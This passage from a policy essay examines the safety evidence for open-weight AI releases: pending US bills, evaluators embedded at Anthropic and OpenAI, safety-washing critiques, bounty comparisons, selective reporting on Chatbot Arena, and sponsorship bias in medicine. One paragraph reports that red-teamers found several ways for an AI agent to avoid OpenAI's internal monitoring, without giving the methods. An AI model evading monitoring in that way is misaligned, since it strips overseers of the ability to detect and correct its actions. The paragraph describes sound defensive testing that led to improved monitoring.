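| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Approval required before an advanced model's release | Support an application, but not replace approval |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Give the evaluators something to check |

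Schiff's bill comes closest to putting the burden of proof on the developer. That matters most for open weights, because the power to block a dangerous model is of little use after release. An approval rule would at least require officials to decide before then.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability might encourage better testing, since a developer would pay for harm its tests had missed. It seems better suited to cases where an AI agent acts in unintended ways than to cases where a criminal deliberately misuses downloaded weights. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months, by which time developers would probably have published several more generations of open models. None of the three bills could stop a company in China from putting weights online, though the government might be able to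 keep American businesses from using them.

A fourth bill, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would make most safety evidence irrelevant. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). The developer of such a system could not get permission by showing that it was safe and could argue only that the ban did not apply.

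### Evaluators inside closed developers

Two developers of leading closed models have given outsiders internal access without a law requiring it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access much like that of its employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

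In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced similar agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

METR's first findings show both the value and the limits of such access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) used internal data to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A regulator who had only the company's report would have missed this. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to trust METR about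 what that evidence contains.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes three weeks of testing by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research. They found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also found that the company had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. In response, OpenAI has begun monitoring all such runs for its most capable models.

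Evaluators with the same access could study open weights before a release, but the terms would need to prevent the developer from delaying their report until after the release. OpenAI's right to ask for a delay is fairly harmless for a closed model, since the company can fix a problem during the delay. With open weights, the public would learn of the danger when nobody could withdraw the model.

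## The charge of safety-washing and the replies to it

Anthropic and OpenAI have given some outside evaluators access, but most of what officials know about open weights before a release still comes from programs that developers design and pay for. Critics who accuse developers of safety-washing say this arrangement suits them. They argue that developers spend trivial sums on tools and contests that address lesser dangers, withhold bad results, and do all this when they need support in government, which leads officials to mistake plenty of activity for safety.

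Different critics make different parts of this case, which comes down to four claims:

- The programs cost companies little. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, accuse some large companies of "benefiting from the free labor of open source contributors".
- They avoid the worst risks. An expert reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) complained of an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" even among the leading companies. The institute said this invites the charge of safety-washing.
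- Bad results go unpublished. Hugging Face warned NTIA that developers can choose flattering measures. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, documented a case involving Meta.
- Effort follows political need. Widder and colleagues argue that powerful companies use openness to strengthen their position as interest in regulation grows.

### What the programs cost

Prize money is the easiest cost to find. OpenAI's $500,000 fund for the gpt-oss challenge averaged about $830 for each of the roughly 600 submissions, and most entrants won nothing. The panel for the 2024 OLMo event paid $7,400 for 200 reports, an average of $37 each. Hiring professional testers would have cost far more, so the complaint about free labor has some merit, although the entrants were volunteers.

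Meta paid $2.3 million in bounties across all its products in 2024. AI Tool Briefing's *Meta's Muse Spark Drops*, an article on a small news site, puts the company's planned capital spending on AI in 2026 at $115 billion to $135 billion. Even the lower figure is 50,000 times the bounty payments. The two sums cover different years and different things, but no reasonable adjustment would make them similar in size.

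Prize money doesn't include salaries and computing, which may cost much more. When OpenAI tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become, it assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing. If OpenAI spent a similar amount on the test, the test cost about twice as much as the prize fund.

Developers' safety programs probably cost little compared with their models. That weakens any argument that the spending proves a company's sincerity, but it doesn't show that the programs fail, since a free filter could prevent a lot of harm for little money.

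### Which risks they cover

The Future of Life Institute compared the bounties of nine companies, using evidence up to June 2026. A panel of seven experts also graded each company's safety practices.

| Company | What its AI bounty covers | Top reward | Grade for risk assessment | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Harmful answers about biology, and security flaws | $35,000 | C+ | C+ |
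| OpenAI | Harmful answers about biology | $25,000 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Security flaws and abuse in Google's AI products | $20,000 | C+ | C |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws | $30,000 | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | Security flaws, but not the model's behavior | $20,000 | D- | F |
| Z.AI | No public program found | None | F | D- |
| Alibaba | No public program found | None | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | No public program found | None | F | F |
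| Mistral | No public program found | None | F | F |

The claim that safety programs for open-weight models avoid the worst risks is largely right about public programs. The companies that pay people to look for dangerous biology answers do so on closed services. Meta, which has published many open models, pays for findings such as ways to extract training data. Z.AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral also publish weights but apparently have no public bounty. OpenAI's challenge did cover open weights, but its topics did not include help with making weapons.

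The charge of safety-washing is less accurate about tests inside companies. By 2026 Meta had addressed the Center for AI Policy's objection to testing with the guardrails on, at least for a newer model, Muse Spark. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta tested versions that refused fewer requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and gave some outside testers access to a version without safety training or filters. SecureBio was one of several outside groups that helped with the biological work.

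But Muse Spark was a closed model at the time, and none of the nine companies ran an important kind of test, a controlled study of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm. Meta's 2024 hacking study, though flawed, was more than any of them did for those models.

### Picking the best score

The clearest documented case of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. The score measures voters' preferences rather than safety, although Ren and colleagues included it among the alignment benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.62 with general ability.

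Singh and colleagues collected a sample of Arena matches from January to March 2025. They found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. Google came next with ten on the main leaderboard, and university labs had none.

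To see how much this could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Luck alone gives an advantage to anyone who enters many times. If $n$ identical copies each have a true score of $\beta$, and chance shifts each measured score $\hat\beta_i$ by a typical amount $s$ (the standard error), then

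$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_n)]\approx\beta+k_n s$$

For normally distributed errors, $k_n$ is about 1.5 for ten copies and 2.0 for 27. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, $s$ is about 11, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average, which is more than the gap between the two copies in the experiment. A company whose versions differ would gain more, though partly from choosing a better model.

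Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they don't know how much Meta gained. Their simulations help little, because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a rival that had complained about how the Arena treated its models, and they disclosed this. The Arena allowed private testing, and developers routinely choose between several candidates before a release.

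Still, the case shows that a large developer will make many private attempts when a test permits it. A company that runs a safety test on its own computers has the same opportunity, and outsiders can't sample its attempts. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many private versions a company can test, perhaps to three at a time. A regulator could likewise ask a company for every score from a safety test.

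### What medicine can say about sponsors

Medical researchers have much better evidence of how sponsors affect results, because they can compare thousands of studies. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, pooled papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion.

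As an invented example, suppose 50 of 100 products work, and independent studies favor 40 of those 50 and 10 of the rest. A product with a favorable result then has an 80% chance of working. At Cochrane's ratio, sponsored studies would favor about 64 products instead of 50. If none of the extra 14 work, the chance falls to 63%. In this example the sponsored result is weaker evidence, though still better than none. The real effect could be smaller if companies mostly study products they already have good reason to think will work.

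Cochrane's reviewers could not explain the difference by poor methods. Sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who got the treatment), but their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. Similarly, Meta summarized its inconclusive hacking study as finding "insignificant uplift".

Publishing the methods may not solve the problem. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. The results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. They favored the sponsor in 90% of trials with a full public protocol and 84% of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

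Drug trials are an imperfect comparison for AI developers' safety tests. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most trial reports declare their funding, and that trials within a field are often similar enough to combine. AI developers use different tests from one another, and there are few independent pre-release tests of open weights to compare theirs with. A drug trial also tests the product that patients will take, while people can alter an open-weight model after its developer has tested it.

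Cochrane's finding is well supported only on whether products work. On harms, which are closer to what an AI safety test measures, the reviewers had only four papers. The ratio was 1.37, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the effect could be large or even go in the opposite direction. The medical evidence gives good reason to suspect that sponsorship affects AI safety results, but it doesn't provide a figure that regulators could use to correct them.

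Researchers may eventually get better data on AI by comparing what paid and unpaid testers find in the same models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it offers to pay all its outside testers and never makes payment depend on the result. The American and British government institutes and METR have no financial ties to the company, though it gives testers free use of its models if they need it. Researchers would also have to allow for selection in which results are published, since testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results obtained before a model's release.

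### What independent graders found

In the table of bounties, companies with more safety programs get better grades from outsiders, as we would expect if the programs were a good guide to their wider safety work. But this evidence is partly circular, because a bounty is one of the six things the graders considered under risk assessment.

Free filters are a better check because the grading did not include them. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard beat the filters from OpenAI, Meta and Google in the tests by Waibl and colleagues described earlier, but the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Alibaba an F for risk assessment. A company can evidently make an excellent filter while telling the public very little about the dangers of its models.

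Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+, and its rank from sixth to fourth. Reviewers credited a more detailed safety framework and more internal and external testing, but said the framework left thresholds undisclosed and gave the board no power over whether to deploy a model. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlighted another finding, that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

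These grades also have problems. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and it acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Its summary praises Meta's bounties for covering catastrophic risks, but according to its detailed evidence, they cover only privacy and security.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) more narrowly scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models and business. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year. Among the six companies scored in every edition, it dropped from first in 2023 to fifth in 2025. The researchers had made the test harder, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the accompanying paper, reports that the average fell from 58 to 40. But most of the other companies whose scores dropped lost fewer than ten points, so the harder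 test does not explain all of Meta's decline.

The five developers of open weights scored higher as a group than the eight closed ones. IBM, which had also argued to NTIA for openness, got 95, the highest score in the index's history. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were all in the bottom half. Developers that publish weights therefore often disclose more, but not always, as Meta's score shows. Much of the index covers matters such as training data, so a low score doesn't prove that a company is hiding bad safety results.

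### Whether effort followed political need

Meta released Llama Guard 4 in 2025, after NTIA had advised against restrictions. If Meta's safety tools were only a defense against regulation, it should have lost interest in them once that threat passed. What Meta did next is less clear, but in August 2026 the *TRACE* benchmark still listed Llama Guard 4 as the newest version, which suggests that Meta had not replaced it.

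Meta's commitment to open weights also lapsed for a while. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sell, because it was available only through Meta's own products or, for selected partners, a private preview. The Next Web (2026) attributed the decision to commercial motives, since a company trying to catch up loses an advantage by giving its innovations away.

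Keeping Muse Spark closed is awkward for Meta, which had told NTIA that open release makes models safer. If Meta believed this applied to Muse Spark, it had a safety reason to publish the weights and did not act on it. However, Meta had also said that some highly advanced models should perhaps go to researchers first, and in April it said it hoped to release later versions openly.

Meta did so within months. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reported a smaller release in August. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) followed in October and advertised that the new model could run on desktop computers. Running it locally is convenient for users, but it also means nobody can monitor what they do with it.

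Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, reported Meta's assurances that the model had received extra safety training and met the thresholds in the company's internal risk framework. An attacker can probably undo the training, as people have with earlier open models. The thresholds matter more, but outsiders can't tell what meeting them involved unless Meta has disclosed them since the reviewers complained in July.

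Meta returned to open weights while Washington was again debating limits on AI, as the theory of political need would predict. But Chinese companies were also leading in open models, and Meta had a commercial reason to offer an American alternative. One company's choices over three years aren't enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

Widder and colleagues have stronger evidence on lobbying than on safety programs. They noticed that some of the loudest calls to exempt open-source AI from regulation came from the large companies that open AI was supposed to challenge. They took no position on whether openness is good in general, and agreed that the most open systems allow some useful auditing. Their later article, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, says powerful actors also try to shape policy by claiming that open AI is bad for safety, so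 the same suspicion applies to companies that sell closed models.

If Meta meant its safety programs mainly as lobbying, they seem to have achieved little in 2024. NTIA's report mentioned none of them. Bastian's article on the news site The Decoder, *Meta continues to advocate for open source AI*, summarized the company's filing and also left out the programs, concentrating on innovation, competition and access.

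### The case for sponsored work

Companies that want to mislead people about safety don't usually help them check its claims. Meta published its Llama Guard filter and CyberSecEval benchmark, which allowed outsiders to expose weaknesses in both. Waibl and colleagues did so for Llama Guard, and Google's Naptime project did so for CyberSecEval. The medical evidence is a reason not to trust a result just because its methods are public, but outsiders can rerun an AI benchmark in a day or two, unlike a clinical trial.

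Without this access, a model can end up with no outside test results, as happened with Meta's Muse Spark. The Future of Life Institute lists results from three public sets of safety tests for the flagship models of eight companies, but none for Muse Spark. The other closed models had scores, so outsiders needed some way to use a model for those tests, but not its weights.

Rivals and academics also find sponsored tools useful. NVIDIA built its filter on Llama 3.1, and researchers compare new filters with Llama Guard. Widder and colleagues would reply that a company gains influence when everyone adopts its tools and standards. That is true, but a small business that installs a good free filter is still better protected than one without a filter.

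Some developers have published unflattering information about their own models and safety work. Meta reported Llama 3's skill at exploiting software flaws, OpenAI listed the recommendations it rejected, and Moonshot published figures on how little its data cuts achieved. Regulators learned more from these admissions than from general assurances, although a cynic could say that companies admit only what won't stop a release, and all three did publish their weights.

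The best argument for sponsored work is that developers can run tests nobody else can. OpenAI used its own training system to make gpt-oss more dangerous, which few outside groups could have matched even with a copy of the model. Before a release, only the developer has the weights, so independent testers depend on its cooperation unless a law gives them access. Without sponsored work, there would usually be no test before release, rather than an independent one. Z.AI told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside tests of GLM-5 before releasing it.

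### Motive and evidence

Much of the argument over safety-washing is about companies' motives, which outsiders can rarely establish. A regulator often does not need to know them. The formula used earlier depends only on how likely a report would be if the release were safe and how likely it would be if the release were unsafe. A company's motives affect those probabilities only through its actions, such as choosing an easy test or leaving out a failure.

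A developer's motives don't determine the quality of its safety evidence. The Allen Institute is a nonprofit and ran the OLMo contest with unusual openness, but the contest provided little evidence about whether the weights had been safe to publish. OpenAI had a commercial interest in releasing gpt-oss, but its worst-case study is among the best evidence any developer has produced about open weights.

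A suspicious motive gives officials reason to look harder at the choices the company made. A bad motive can affect less if the company fixed the test and the pass mark in advance and published every result. A sincere company can also mislead, because reporting only the best result from several tests weakens the evidence just as much when the developer simply thought that result was the most interesting.
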